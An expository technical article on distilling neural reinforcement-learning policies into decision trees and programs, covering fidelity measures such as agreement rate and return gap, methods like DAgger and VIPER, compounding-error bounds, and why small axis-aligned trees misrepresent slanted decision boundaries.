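# Where distilled surrogate policies diverge from the neural policies they imitate

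## What a distilled policy is and how its match to the teacher is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step the agent is in some state, takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward, a number that scores the step. The rule that gives an action for each state is the agent's policy, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. The policy is often a neural network with thousands of parameters or more, and nobody can tell by reading them what the network will do in a given situation. A common response is to fit a second, much simpler policy that a person can read, such as a decision tree, a short program or a formula, to the network's decisions. The network is called the teacher, the readable copy is called the surrogate, and fitting the surrogate to the teacher is called distillation. Saulières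 (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counted 34 works up to 2024 that do this, 17 of them with decision trees. The survey separately lists another 54 in which the agent learns a readable policy directly.

A surrogate with a handful of rules will rarely reproduce every decision of a large network, so the two give different actions in some states. How much that matters depends on which states they are, how often a run reaches them, and what the surrogate is for. Published scores tend to summarize all of this in one or two averages, which are easy to misread without knowing which states went into them.

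### Cart-pole, a tree and a program

Cart-pole is the usual small example. A free hinge joins a pole to a cart, and the agent has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. The state consists of four numbers, which are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and velocity. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which each number starts at a random value within 0.05 of zero and the agent earns a reward of 1 per time step. The run ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart gets 2.4 units from the centre, or after 200 steps. A complete run is called a rollout, and the total reward over a rollout is the return. Here the return is the number of steps before the run ends, so it cannot exceed 200. Dahlin and colleagues trained a teacher with 38,531 parameters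 for this task.

A decision tree for the same task can fit on an index card. To get an action from it, a reader starts at the top node, compares one state variable with that node's threshold, goes left or right depending on the result, and repeats this until a leaf gives the action. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, print a cart-pole tree with four leaves. They trained it directly on reward, without a teacher, but a distilled tree has the same form. They summarize its four paths roughly as pushing left if the pole leans left and is turning left, pushing right if it leans right and is turning right, and pushing towards the lean if it leans one way and is turning the other. Taken literally, this means always pushing towards the lean, which would need only two leaves. Anything the other two leaves contribute must lie in the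 exact thresholds, which the summary leaves out.

A program can be shorter still. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for programs that imitate a neural teacher, and the one they print for cart-pole comes to this:

```
if (sum of recent cart positions) - (latest pole velocity) > 0
then push left
else push right
```

Unlike the tree, this program uses the cart's last few positions as well as the current reading as its "state".

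Many surrogates in the literature are much larger. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports trees with about 1,800 internal nodes per agent. A reader can trace any single decision through such a tree, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that no human can work through the computation of a deep tree unaided. A large tree may therefore match its teacher closely and still be hard to understand, and keeping the tree small enough to understand limits how closely it can match.

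### Three ways of fitting a surrogate

The simplest method is behaviour cloning. Run the teacher, write down every state it visits and the action it takes there, and hand the list to an ordinary learning algorithm for classification. For trees this is usually CART, which splits the data again and again on single variables and thresholds until each group is uniform enough to become a leaf. Write $\pi^*$ for the teacher, $\hat\pi$ for the surrogate and $d_\pi$ for the visited-state distribution of a policy $\pi$, meaning how often each state occurs when $\pi$ is in control. (The star often marks an optimal policy in this field; here it marks the teacher, which may be far from optimal.) Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the objective as

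$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s,\pi)]$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of allowed surrogates, say all trees of depth 3, and $\ell$ is a penalty for differing from the teacher in state $s$. The subscript under the expectation is the important part: the average runs over the teacher's states. Dahlin and colleagues fitted their cart-pole trees in this way, on 148,452 state-action pairs from 750 teacher rollouts. They also evened out the data so that both actions appeared equally often, which shifts the mix of states a little away from what the teacher really visits.

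When a surrogate trained by behaviour cloning takes control, one wrong action may lead to a state unlike any in its training data, where it is more likely to err again. Verma and colleagues give the example of a program that steers a simulated car into a wall. The neural teacher never drives into walls, so its rollouts lack the examples the program needs to learn what to do there.

DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the method of Ross and colleagues, collects those examples. It first trains a surrogate by behaviour cloning. It then rolls out the surrogate, records each state the surrogate reaches along with the action the teacher would take there, adds these pairs to the data, and refits the surrogate on everything collected so far. It repeats this for a set number of rounds and keeps the surrogate with the best validation score. The teacher can optionally take some of the steps during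 data collection, which is useful early on when the surrogate is still poor.

DAgger requires a teacher that can supply an action for any state on request. A neural network can do this because it gives an output for any input. The output may be poor in states far from those in the network's training, but DAgger trains the student to copy it regardless.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a variant of DAgger for decision trees. VIPER adds information about how much each decision matters, which requires two quantities. The value $V(s)$ is the expected return from following the teacher from state $s$ onwards. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and following the teacher afterwards. (If the number of steps is limited, both also depend on how many steps remain, but the formulas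 here omit that index.) The loop runs as follows.

1. Roll out the current tree several times and record the states. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the teacher drives.
2. Have the teacher label each state with its own action.
3. Add the labelled states to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. Draw a fresh sample from the data, picking each state with a probability proportional to the weight $V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$.
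5. Fit a new tree to the sample with CART, and go back to step 1.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that does best in cross-validation. For the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds with 10 rollouts each.

The weight in step 4 is the teacher's expected return from a state minus its expected return if it first takes the worst action there. As an invented example, suppose 120 steps of a cart-pole run remain and the teacher would survive all of them, so $V$ is 120. With the pole upright and still, a wrong push makes little difference because the next push can undo it. The lower of the two action values is 119.5, and the weight is 0.5. With the pole close to the 12-degree limit, a wrong push ends the run after five steps, so the weight is 115. The second state is a critical state, meaning that a wrong action loses much of the remaining return. It is 230 times as likely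 as the first to enter the sample, so it has much more influence on the tree that CART fits.

Some teachers output action probabilities but not action values. For these teachers, VIPER replaces $Q(s,a)$ with the log probability $\log \pi^*(s,a)$. The weight then reflects how strongly the teacher favours one action over another, which serves as a proxy for the reward at stake.

### Three measures, and whose states they average over

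The most common measure of a match is the agreement rate, which papers often call fidelity. Take a set $D$ of test states and count how often the two policies give the same action:

$$\text{agreement}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s\in D}\mathbf{1}[\hat\pi(s)=\pi^*(s)]$$

The bracket is 1 when the actions match and 0 otherwise, so every disagreement counts the same, whether it is harmless or fatal. The formula does not specify $D$, and authors choose it differently. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* uses 20,000 held-out state-action pairs. Held-out pairs normally come from the same rollouts as the training data, so after behaviour cloning they are a sample of the teacher's states. Dahlin and colleagues tested 10,000 cart-pole states on a regular grid with ten values per variable. They note that the grid probably includes states that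 no good controller encounters. It also leaves out faster states, because it caps both velocities at 0.05, the largest starting value, although the task puts no limit on velocity.

The same two policies can have quite different agreement rates on different sets of states. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that the teacher always keeps the pole within 2 degrees of upright, and that the surrogate agrees with it on 99% of states within that range but on only half of the states outside it. On states from the teacher's rollouts, the agreement rate is 99%. If the surrogate's errors leave the pole outside that range a fifth of the time when it is in control, the agreement rate on its own rollouts is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 89%.

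*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) describes a grid world in which the agent has to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. The teacher often passed through the right-hand part of the grid. A small VIPER tree had leaves that copied the teacher's actions there, but the tree never went there when it controlled the agent. Those leaves count toward the agreement rate when it is measured on the teacher's states, but not when it is measured on the tree's own states.

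When actions are continuous, such as an amount of force, exact agreement is too strict a measure. *ORCAID* (2026), a method that fits rules to continuous-action policies, instead uses the mean squared difference between the teacher's and the surrogate's outputs on test data. As with exact agreement, the result can depend on which policy's states the data contain.

The return gap ignores individual decisions and compares totals. With $s_0$ for the start state and a superscript for the policy in control, it is

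$$V^{\pi^*}(s_0) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_0)$$

In practice one runs each policy many times and subtracts the average returns. (*ORCAID* divides one by the other, which gives a ratio that is easier to compare across tasks.) Each policy is on its own here: the teacher's return comes from the teacher's states and the surrogate's return from the surrogate's states, and at no point does anyone compare the two policies in the same state. A gap of zero therefore means equal scores and nothing more. Dahlin and colleagues make this point, and they propose a finer version. They start both policies from the same $m$ states, spread over the state space, and compute the root mean square of the differences in return:

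$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s}\left(V^{\pi^*}(s)-V^{\hat\pi}(s)\right)^2}$$

They then divide by the largest value so that the result does not depend on the scale of the reward. Because the differences are squared, starts where the surrogate does worse can no longer cancel out starts where it does better. Two policies that reach the same return from every start by different means would still get a perfect score of zero.

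Value loss sits between the other two measures. For a single state it is

$$\ell(s,\hat\pi) = V^{\pi^*}(s) - Q^{\pi^*}(s,\hat\pi(s))$$

or, in words, what it would cost to let the surrogate choose one action in $s$ and then hand control back to the teacher. If the surrogate picks the teacher's action the loss is zero. It is also zero if the surrogate picks a different action that is just as good. And it can be negative, since a teacher that is not optimal leaves room for a better choice. Computing it requires the teacher's action values, and in most applications these are themselves estimates from a neural network.

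Bastani and colleagues prove an identity that ties value loss to the return gap. For rollouts of $T$ steps,

$$V^{\pi^*}(s_0) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_0) = T\cdot\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\hat\pi}}[\ell(s,\hat\pi)]$$

The identity can be derived by comparing a series of runs. The teacher controls the first run throughout, the surrogate takes the first step in the second run and the first two steps in the third, and so on until the surrogate controls the whole run. Each extra surrogate step lowers the expected return by the average value loss in the states where that step is taken, and the $T$ reductions add up to the whole gap between teacher and surrogate. These states come from the surrogate's own distribution, because the surrogate has chosen every earlier action. If the loss is averaged over the teacher's states instead, the identity no longer holds. A surrogate can therefore have almost no value loss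 on the teacher's rollouts and still collect far less reward than the teacher, if its few errors lead to states the teacher never visits.

### Kinds of divergence

A single score can hide several quite different ways for the surrogate and the teacher to part company.

- They may differ in rare states, which do occur in normal rollouts but too seldom to move an average. If a state comes up once in 10,000 steps and the surrogate is always wrong there, this lowers the agreement rate by a hundredth of a percentage point. In a critical state, that one error may end the run.
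- They may differ in off-distribution states, which the fitting data barely cover or do not cover at all. The thresholds of a tree divide up the entire state space, so even the strangest state falls into some leaf and gets that leaf's action. The network also produces an action there, by a different kind of extrapolation, and no data point has forced the two to coincide.
- Someone may go looking for a difference. Each split in an ordinary tree tests one variable at a time, as *MAVIPER* (2022), an extension of VIPER to several agents, describes, so the regions it assigns to different actions have straight edges parallel to the axes. The network's regions can have any shape, and where the two sets of edges do not line up there are strips of disagreement. A random sample may miss a thin strip, while an adversary who can nudge the state, or the agent's reading of it, needs only one point inside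 it. Such a point is a counterexample to the claim that the policies match.
- The two may drift apart over a rollout. Start both from the same state, and after the first differing action they are in different states. From then on even identical rules can give different actions, because the inputs differ. Some systems pull the runs back together within a few steps and others let them separate for good.
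- They may earn the same return by different behaviour. One cart-pole controller can hold the cart near the centre while another lets it wander slowly towards the edge, and both can score 200. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree switched rapidly back and forth between force levels where its teacher applied smoothly varying force, a difference that a reward for keeping a pole upright need not register.

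These overlap because drift is one of the main ways a surrogate ends up in off-distribution states, and those states are a good place for an adversary to search.

### Replacing the network or explaining it

Whether a divergence is a problem depends on the surrogate's purpose. In some projects, the surrogate replaces the network. Bastani and colleagues distil trees to run in place of networks because existing tools can prove safety properties of a tree far more easily than of a network. In other projects, the network stays in control and the surrogate is used to explain it. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) fits a tree with DAgger purely to extract a description of how an agent behaves.

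The literature does not always distinguish between distilling a policy to verify it and distilling one to explain an existing agent. Bastani and colleagues developed VIPER for verification and contrasted that aim with earlier work on interpretability. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), a paper on learning trees directly, nevertheless lists VIPER among the methods for explaining an existing agent.

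When a distilled tree replaces the network, the network is needed only to train the tree. After that, it doesn't matter whether the network would have acted the same way, provided the tree collects enough reward and stays safe. The relevant states are the ones the tree itself visits, so the difference in return between the tree and the network is a sensible main measure. Departing from the network is welcome if the tree does better. A proof about the tree applies directly to the deployed policy.

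All of those judgements change when the tree is used to explain the network. The network is now the one acting, so the states it visits matter most. Every disagreement makes the tree wrong about the network, even when it doesn't reduce reward or the tree's action is better. A proof about the tree doesn't by itself prove anything about the network. People also often consult an explanation to learn what the network would do in situations that haven't come up yet. This involves off-distribution states, where neither the teacher's rollouts nor the surrogate's provide much of a check on the explanation.

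The fitting methods tend to suit a surrogate meant to replace the network more than one meant to explain it. DAgger gathers states that the surrogate visits, including many the network would never enter, and VIPER gives little weight to states where the choice of action hardly affects the return. This is a good use of a small tree that will serve as a controller, but the tree may be least faithful in the ordinary, low-stakes states where the network could spend most of its time, which makes it less useful for finding out what the network does.

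## Theory of how single errors grow over a rollout

In control, unlike in ordinary classification, an error on one input affects the next, because each action helps determine the next state. Ross and colleagues saw this in the video game Super Mario Bros. Their teacher was a planning algorithm that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, but the behaviour-cloned controller often got stuck against them. The teacher never got into that position, so its rollouts contained no example of how to get out of it, and adding more rollouts didn't help.

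Researchers call the growth of single errors over a rollout compounding error, because each mistake can make the next one more likely. In most of the theory, they try to bound the damage using the error rate per step and the length of the rollout.

### From an error rate to a lost return

Let $T$ be the number of steps in a rollout, and let $\varepsilon$ be the share of the teacher's states in which the surrogate picks a different action. If $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and $T = 200$, the length of a full cart-pole run, the surrogate disagrees with the teacher in an average of two states per teacher rollout. If disagreements at different steps are independent, the chance that a rollout contains none is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. So a surrogate with 99% agreement diverges from the teacher in roughly seven rollouts out of eight.

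We assume here that disagreements are independent because it simplifies the analysis. Real disagreements tend to cluster, since neighbouring steps have similar states. An average of two disagreements per rollout could mean that every rollout has exactly two, or that 99% have none and the policies disagree at every step of the other 1%.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound for behaviour cloning that grows with the square of the horizon $T$. If the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, it is

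$$V^{\pi^*}(s_0) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_0) \le T^2\varepsilon$$

For deterministic policies, an inequality from *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a short derivation of the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound on the gap in expected return. If the teacher and the surrogate start in the same state and face the same random events, they pass through identical states and collect identical rewards until they first disagree. Their returns are therefore equal if they never disagree, and otherwise differ by at most $T$, since no return can exceed $T$. This means the gap is at most $T$ times the probability that a teacher rollout contains at least one disagreement. That probability is at most the sum of the disagreement probabilities at the individual steps, which is $T\varepsilon$. One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the surrogate can err, and the other from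 the number of steps an error can affect.

With the numbers above, the bound is $200^2 \times 0.01 = 400$. The surrogate can't lose more than 200 steps, so the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/T$, here 0.5%. To guarantee a loss of at most 20 steps, the agreement rate would have to be at least 99.95%.

The loss can be as large as the bound allows. Suppose a surrogate chooses wrongly in the first state of every rollout and nothing can repair the mistake. If it agrees with the teacher in the other 199 states of each teacher rollout, its agreement rate is 99.5%, but it still loses everything. Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction example in which each prediction uses the previous one as input. With a 1% error rate on correct inputs and 200 steps, their formula gives about 76 expected mistakes, compared with two if mistakes didn't affect later predictions.

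Evenly spread errors are less destructive. If the 1% disagreements are independent and the surrogate earns no reward from the first one onwards, it loses the reward from about 114 of the 200 steps on average. This loss is still large, but it is far below 400, even though the calculation assumes that the surrogate never recovers from an error.

### What recovery is worth

In many tasks a single wrong action does little harm. For example, a car that drifts towards the edge of its lane can steer back. Accounting for this requires the identity from the previous section, which is Lemma 2.1 in the VIPER paper by Bastani and colleagues. For any surrogate policy, the return gap equals $T$ times the average value loss on the surrogate's own states.

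Now let $u$ be the most that one deviation can cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The value loss is zero wherever the two policies agree and at most $u$ wherever they disagree. Write $\hat\varepsilon$ for the disagreement rate on the surrogate's own states. The return gap is then at most

$$uT\hat\varepsilon$$

Ross and colleagues prove this bound for DAgger-style training. If the teacher always recovers from a deviation with a loss of at most 3 steps, a surrogate that disagrees with the teacher on 1% of the states it visits loses at most $3 \times 200 \times 0.01 = 6$ steps. If one deviation can lose the whole rollout, $u$ is 200 and the bound is again 400 steps.

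However, $u$ is a maximum, so one critical state is enough to make it large. Bastani and colleagues give cart-pole as a case where $u$ can grow in proportion to $T$, because all later reward is lost once the pole has fallen. The value of $u$ also depends on the teacher's ability to recover. After a few bad actions, the agent may be in a state that never appeared in the teacher network's training. A network that handles normal driving well may be unable to recover once the car is sideways, and then $u$ is large even in an environment where mistakes can be corrected.

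### What DAgger and VIPER guarantee

The bound above requires a low disagreement rate on the surrogate's own states. DAgger, unlike behaviour cloning, is designed to achieve this, and the proof that it succeeds has three steps.

1. In each round, the current surrogate collects the states. Its error on that round's data is therefore its error on its own states.
2. Refitting on all the data so far is a known strategy in online learning, called follow-the-leader. For suitable losses it has no regret, which means that its average error over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight.
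3. Among the surrogates from all rounds, at least one does no worse than the average, and validation can pick it out.

The best surrogate in the sequence has a return gap of at most $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best policy in the allowed set $\Pi$ on the pooled states from $N$ rounds. This bound requires on the order of $uT$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, if each round supplies unlimited rollouts. With only a few rollouts per round, the proof requires roughly $u^2T^2$ rounds.

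The argument does not guarantee that $\varepsilon_N$ is small. If every tree of depth 3 disagrees with the teacher on at least a tenth of the pooled states, DAgger cannot bring $\varepsilon_N$ below 10%.

VIPER changes the loss. The idea of scoring an action by what it costs later is older. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2014) introduced AggreVaTe, an extension of DAgger that tries an action at a random time, observes how much cost the expert incurs afterwards, and learns to choose actions for which that cost is low. Bastani and colleagues multiply each disagreement by the weight $V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$. Let $\tilde\varepsilon_N$ be the smallest average of this weighted loss that any policy in $\Pi$ achieves on the pooled states. Their Theorem 2.2 concerns the version of the algorithm that trains on this loss directly. With probability at least $1-\delta$, one of its $N$ policies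 satisfies

$$V^{\pi^*}(s_0) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_0) \le T\tilde\varepsilon_N + \tilde O(1)$$

provided that $N$ is of the order of $\ell_{\max}^2 T^2 \log(1/\delta)$, where $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest possible weighted loss and the tilde on $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic factors.

The factor $u$ is now absorbed into $\tilde\varepsilon_N$, which weights each disagreement by the weight of the state where it occurs instead of the largest weight of any state. Suppose the two invented cart-pole states from the previous section keep fixed weights of 0.5 (pole upright) and 115 (pole about to fall) throughout the run, and the best policy disagrees with the teacher on 1% of the pooled states. If all the disagreements occur in upright states, $T\tilde\varepsilon_N$ is $200 \times 0.01 \times 0.5 = 1$ step. If one in ten occurs when the pole is about to fall, it is about 24 steps. The bound with $u = 115$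 gives 230 steps in both cases.

The number of rounds the theorem requires grows with $\ell_{\max}^2T^2$, which is about 530 million for $\ell_{\max} = 115$ and $T = 200$, before constants and logarithms. Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds for Pong. Nobody could run the algorithm long enough for the theorem to apply in a case like this, so it is best read as an explanation of why weighting by value makes sense.

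### Why decision trees fall outside the guarantee

Step 2 of the DAgger argument requires a loss that is convex in the policy's parameters, meaning that the loss halfway between any two parameter settings is no higher than the average of the losses at those settings. A linear controller with a suitable loss has this property, but a tree doesn't. As the threshold of a split moves along its variable, the loss stays flat until a training example switches branches, and then it jumps. There is also no obvious halfway point between a tree that first tests the pole's angle and one that first tests the cart's position.

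Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that no online learning algorithm with the required guarantees exists for trees, and they use CART on the pooled data as a heuristic. CART chooses one split at a time, so it may not find the best tree even for that data. Strictly speaking, VIPER therefore has no performance guarantee for the trees it is known for.

Lemma 2.1 and the bound $uT\hat\varepsilon$ still hold, because they make no assumption about how the surrogate was obtained. Rolling out a finished tree many times and recording the teacher's action in every state visited gives an estimate of $\hat\varepsilon$ for that tree. Convexity is needed only to guarantee in advance that $\hat\varepsilon$ will be low. The value of $u$ remains a problem, because it depends on the teacher's action values, which are usually estimates, and on the worst state the tree can reach.

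### From return to agreement

All of these results bound the return that the surrogate loses. A small return gap does not imply high agreement, because value loss ignores disagreements between equally good actions and lets better actions in some states offset mistakes in others. Bastani and colleagues construct a task where a policy that disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere gets nearly the same return. A tree meant to explain the network needs high agreement, which these bounds do not guarantee.

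The same reasoning about first disagreements does give a limited result on how well agreement carries over from one policy's states to the other's. Two deterministic policies that start together and face the same random events first disagree at the same step, whichever is in control. Foster and colleagues use this symmetry in their proofs. The chance of a rollout without any disagreement is therefore the same under both policies. After the first disagreement, the two could disagree at every remaining step. So if the disagreement rate is $\hat\varepsilon$ on the surrogate's states, it is at most $T\hat\varepsilon$ on the teacher's states, and the same holds in reverse.

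Suppose a DAgger-trained tree agrees with its teacher network on 99.9% of the states in the tree's own 200-step rollouts. This guarantees only 80% agreement on the teacher's rollouts, and 99.5% agreement on the tree's rollouts would guarantee none. Actual agreement on the teacher's rollouts may be much higher. It is easy to measure by rolling out the teacher, but it can't be inferred from agreement on the tree's own states.

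### When the horizon penalty disappears

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard argument for DAgger over behaviour cloning. Foster and colleagues showed that the penalty is partly a result of how behaviour cloning measures its errors. If one simply counts disagreements, $n$ teacher rollouts bring the error per step down to the order of $\log|\Pi|/n$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the allowed set. Multiplying by $T^2$ gives the familiar bound. They instead consider a surrogate that outputs action probabilities and minimize the logarithmic loss

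$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}$$

over the actions $a_t^i$ that the teacher took in states $s_t^i$. For a deterministic teacher, the return gap is then at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $R$ is the largest possible return. In cart-pole $R$ equals $T$, so the number of rollouts needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. In a task that pays a single point for reaching a goal, $R$ is 1 and the horizon drops out altogether.

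This is because the inner sum is the negative log probability of the teacher's entire sequence of actions. Minimizing it fits the distribution of whole rollouts, which directly controls how often a rollout contains any disagreement. The older argument starts from a per-step error and multiplies by $T$ to reach the same quantity.

Foster and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, no method can improve on this in general. In some tasks with two states and two actions, every imitation algorithm loses at least a constant times $T/n$, even if it can query the teacher as DAgger does and no deviation loses more than 1. DAgger can still help for particular sets of policies.

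This result requires the surrogate to use the same rule at every step, or at least share most of its parameters across steps. With a separate rule per step, $\log|\Pi|$ itself grows with $T$ and the quadratic dependence returns. The allowed set $\Pi$ must also contain the teacher, an assumption known as realizability. If the teacher samples its actions from a distribution and every step carries reward, the number of rollouts needed again grows with $T^2$ in the worst case.

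The experiments meet this last condition by design, because the imitator has the same network architecture as the teacher. The loss relative to the teacher did not grow much with the horizon for a simulated walking figure or the Atari game Beamrider. It did grow in a task that required closing a sequence of brackets in the right order, where longer sequences also called for a more complex policy.

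Small trees keep this bound low, but they don't satisfy its realizability assumption. For cart-pole, with 4 variables, 100 candidate thresholds per variable and 2 actions, there are at most $400^7 \times 2^8$ depth-3 trees, a number whose logarithm is only about 47. With 10,000 teacher rollouts and $\delta = 5\%$, the bound is about 8 steps out of 200, which would be a useful guarantee if the teacher were one of these trees.

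### Continuous actions

When the action is a force or a steering angle, the error can grow much faster than $T^2$. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, study systems that look easy. The dynamics and the teacher are smooth and deterministic, and the effect of any disturbance dies out exponentially, both when the system runs without control and when the teacher controls it. The imitator sees only teacher rollouts and doesn't know the dynamics. They construct a family of such problems in which some imitator can get its error on the teacher's states down to the order of $\varepsilon_n$, a quantity that shrinks as the number of rollouts $n$ grows. Yet for every algorithm that returns a smooth deterministic policy, there is a problem in the family where the extra cost in operation is at least a constant times

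$$\min\{1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\; c\}$$

where $c$ is a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is. For $T = 200$, $1.05^T$ is about 17,000.

The proof constructs two systems that the imitator can't distinguish from its data. Each system has its own teacher, whose control keeps that system stable but would destabilize the other. Applying no control would be safe in both, but it wouldn't match the teacher's actions. Any smooth policy that matches them on the data will make one of the two systems unstable, and small errors then multiply at each step. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control ended with less error than any of the learned policies.

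The earlier bounds don't rule this out because their $\varepsilon$ is the rate at which the surrogate's action differs at all from the teacher's. With continuous actions, a surrogate can be very close to the teacher everywhere and still never output exactly the same action, so $\varepsilon$ is 100%. One could round the actions to a grid before comparing them, but Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding error can itself compound exponentially.

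How much of this applies to readable surrogates depends on their form. The theorem covers policies such as a single smooth formula fitted to teacher rollouts. A tree with a fixed force in each leaf isn't smooth, because its output jumps at every threshold, so the lower bound doesn't apply to it. This doesn't prove that the tree will succeed. Such a tree is also a form of rounding, so the warning about grids is relevant to it.

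Several conditions can limit this error growth. If the surrogate keeps the system stable, its performance falls short of the teacher's by at most a fixed multiple of the error on the teacher's states, whatever the horizon. Teacher data that spread widely enough over the state space also help. The results on error growth concern imitators that only get recordings, but in distillation the teacher is a network on the same computer, and there is usually a simulator too, so DAgger-style queries are easy to make. Such queries are impossible with only logs of a deployed controller. In that case, Simchowitz and colleagues show that for systems that are unstable without control, exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case for any kind of policy.

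### Surrogates too small to contain the teacher

Realizability is the assumption that a small tree breaks most clearly. A network with 38,531 parameters is almost certainly not equal to any tree with eight leaves, and the point of distilling it was to get something simpler. Foster and colleagues treat this case briefly. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$ be the disagreement rate, on the teacher's states, of the best policy in $\Pi$. Behaviour cloning that counts disagreements then has a return gap of the order of

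$$RT\left(\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n} + \varepsilon_{\text{apx}}\right)$$

and they note that this is tight in general. More rollouts shrink the first term in the bracket and leave the second alone. When every step carries reward, what remains is $T^2\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$, so the quadratic penalty is back, and it now comes from the size of the tree.

The logarithmic loss does give a bound without the extra factor of $T$, but this bound depends on a much stricter measure of closeness, the chi-squared divergence between the teacher's and the surrogate's distributions over whole rollouts. For a tree with one fixed action per leaf, this divergence is infinite as soon as the tree disagrees with the teacher in any state the teacher visits. Giving the leaves probabilities can make the divergence finite, but it still grows with the horizon. If the tree puts 99% on the teacher's action at each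 of 200 steps, the divergence is $0.99^{-200} - 1$, or about 6.5, and the resulting bound is more than six times the largest possible return.

In *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) fit a tree to teacher rollouts by minimizing how much worse the tree's actions are than the teacher's, summed over the teacher's states. This assumes that the tree will visit the same states as the teacher. They consider the assumption harmless with unlimited data and no limit on the tree, but expect a real mismatch when the tree is kept small enough to serve as an explanation. To address this, they add a penalty whenever the tree's action differs from the teacher's. They are also wary of using DAgger here, because it adds states that the teacher may never encounter but that still affect the tree's structure.

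Another result from Foster and colleagues helps explain why DAgger can still produce small trees that score well. They describe two-step tasks in which the teacher's behaviour at the first step is very complicated, but correcting a mistake at the second step is simple. Behaviour cloning has to learn the complicated behaviour, which takes many rollouts. DAgger can learn the correction without learning the first step, and match the teacher's return exactly after a handful of episodes. They call the example somewhat contrived, and its teacher is stochastic, unlike most teachers in distillation. But a small tree trained with DAgger may well do something similar. It would then match the network's return, but a reader could learn very little from the tree's first action about what the network does at that step.

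## Theory of what an agreement score leaves open

When an ordinary decision tree agrees with its teacher on 97% of test states, simple geometry shows where many of the differences in the other 3% must lie.

### Errors along a slanted boundary

A cart-pole teacher might push right whenever the pole's angle plus its angular velocity, in suitable units, is positive, and left otherwise. On a plot of these two variables, the boundary between the actions is a slanted line. If we rescale both variables to run from 0 to 1 and reverse the velocity axis, the boundary becomes the diagonal of a unit square, with "push right" above it and "push left" below.

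An ordinary tree can't reproduce this diagonal, because it can only cut the square into rectangles. *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees* describes the resulting approximation as a "staircase-like structure". To see how good it can be, cut the square into $n$ vertical strips of equal width. Give each strip one threshold, at the height where the diagonal crosses the middle of the strip. Each strip then has two leaves, so the tree has $2n$. The tree and the teacher disagree in two small triangles per strip, whose short sides have length $1/(2n)$. Each triangle has area $1/(8n^2)$, and together they cover

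$$2n\cdot\frac{1}{8n^2}=\frac{1}{4n}$$

of the square. With eight strips, that makes 16 leaves and disagreement on 1/32 of the area, or about 3%. Halving the disagreement takes twice as many leaves, and 99.9% agreement takes 500. Additional variables make the problem worse. If the boundary is a tilted plane on which a third variable equals the average of the other two, the same method needs a 5 × 5 grid of columns, with 50 leaves, to get down to about 3%.

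All the errors of the 16-leaf tree lie within 1/16 of the diagonal, measured vertically. This band covers about 12% of the square, and the tree is wrong about a quarter of the time inside it. The 97% agreement rate therefore holds only for test states spread evenly over the whole square. A controller that balances a pole well keeps both the angle and the velocity close to zero, which keeps its states near the diagonal. If its rollouts stayed inside the band and covered it evenly, the agreement rate would be about 74%.

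Errors near the teacher's decision boundary may well do little harm when a tree replaces the network. If the teacher picks the action with the higher action value, and these values change smoothly from state to state, the two actions are worth the same on the boundary and almost the same close to it. The small losses could still add up over a rollout.

The tree can still mislead readers if it is supposed to explain the network. The network's switching point moves steadily with velocity, but the tree divides velocity into eight strips and applies a fixed rule within each. In the strip from 0.25 to 0.375, the rule is to push right above 0.3125. A reader could easily but wrongly conclude that small changes in velocity within that strip make no difference to the network, and that its switching point jumps at 0.375, when that edge comes from the tree.

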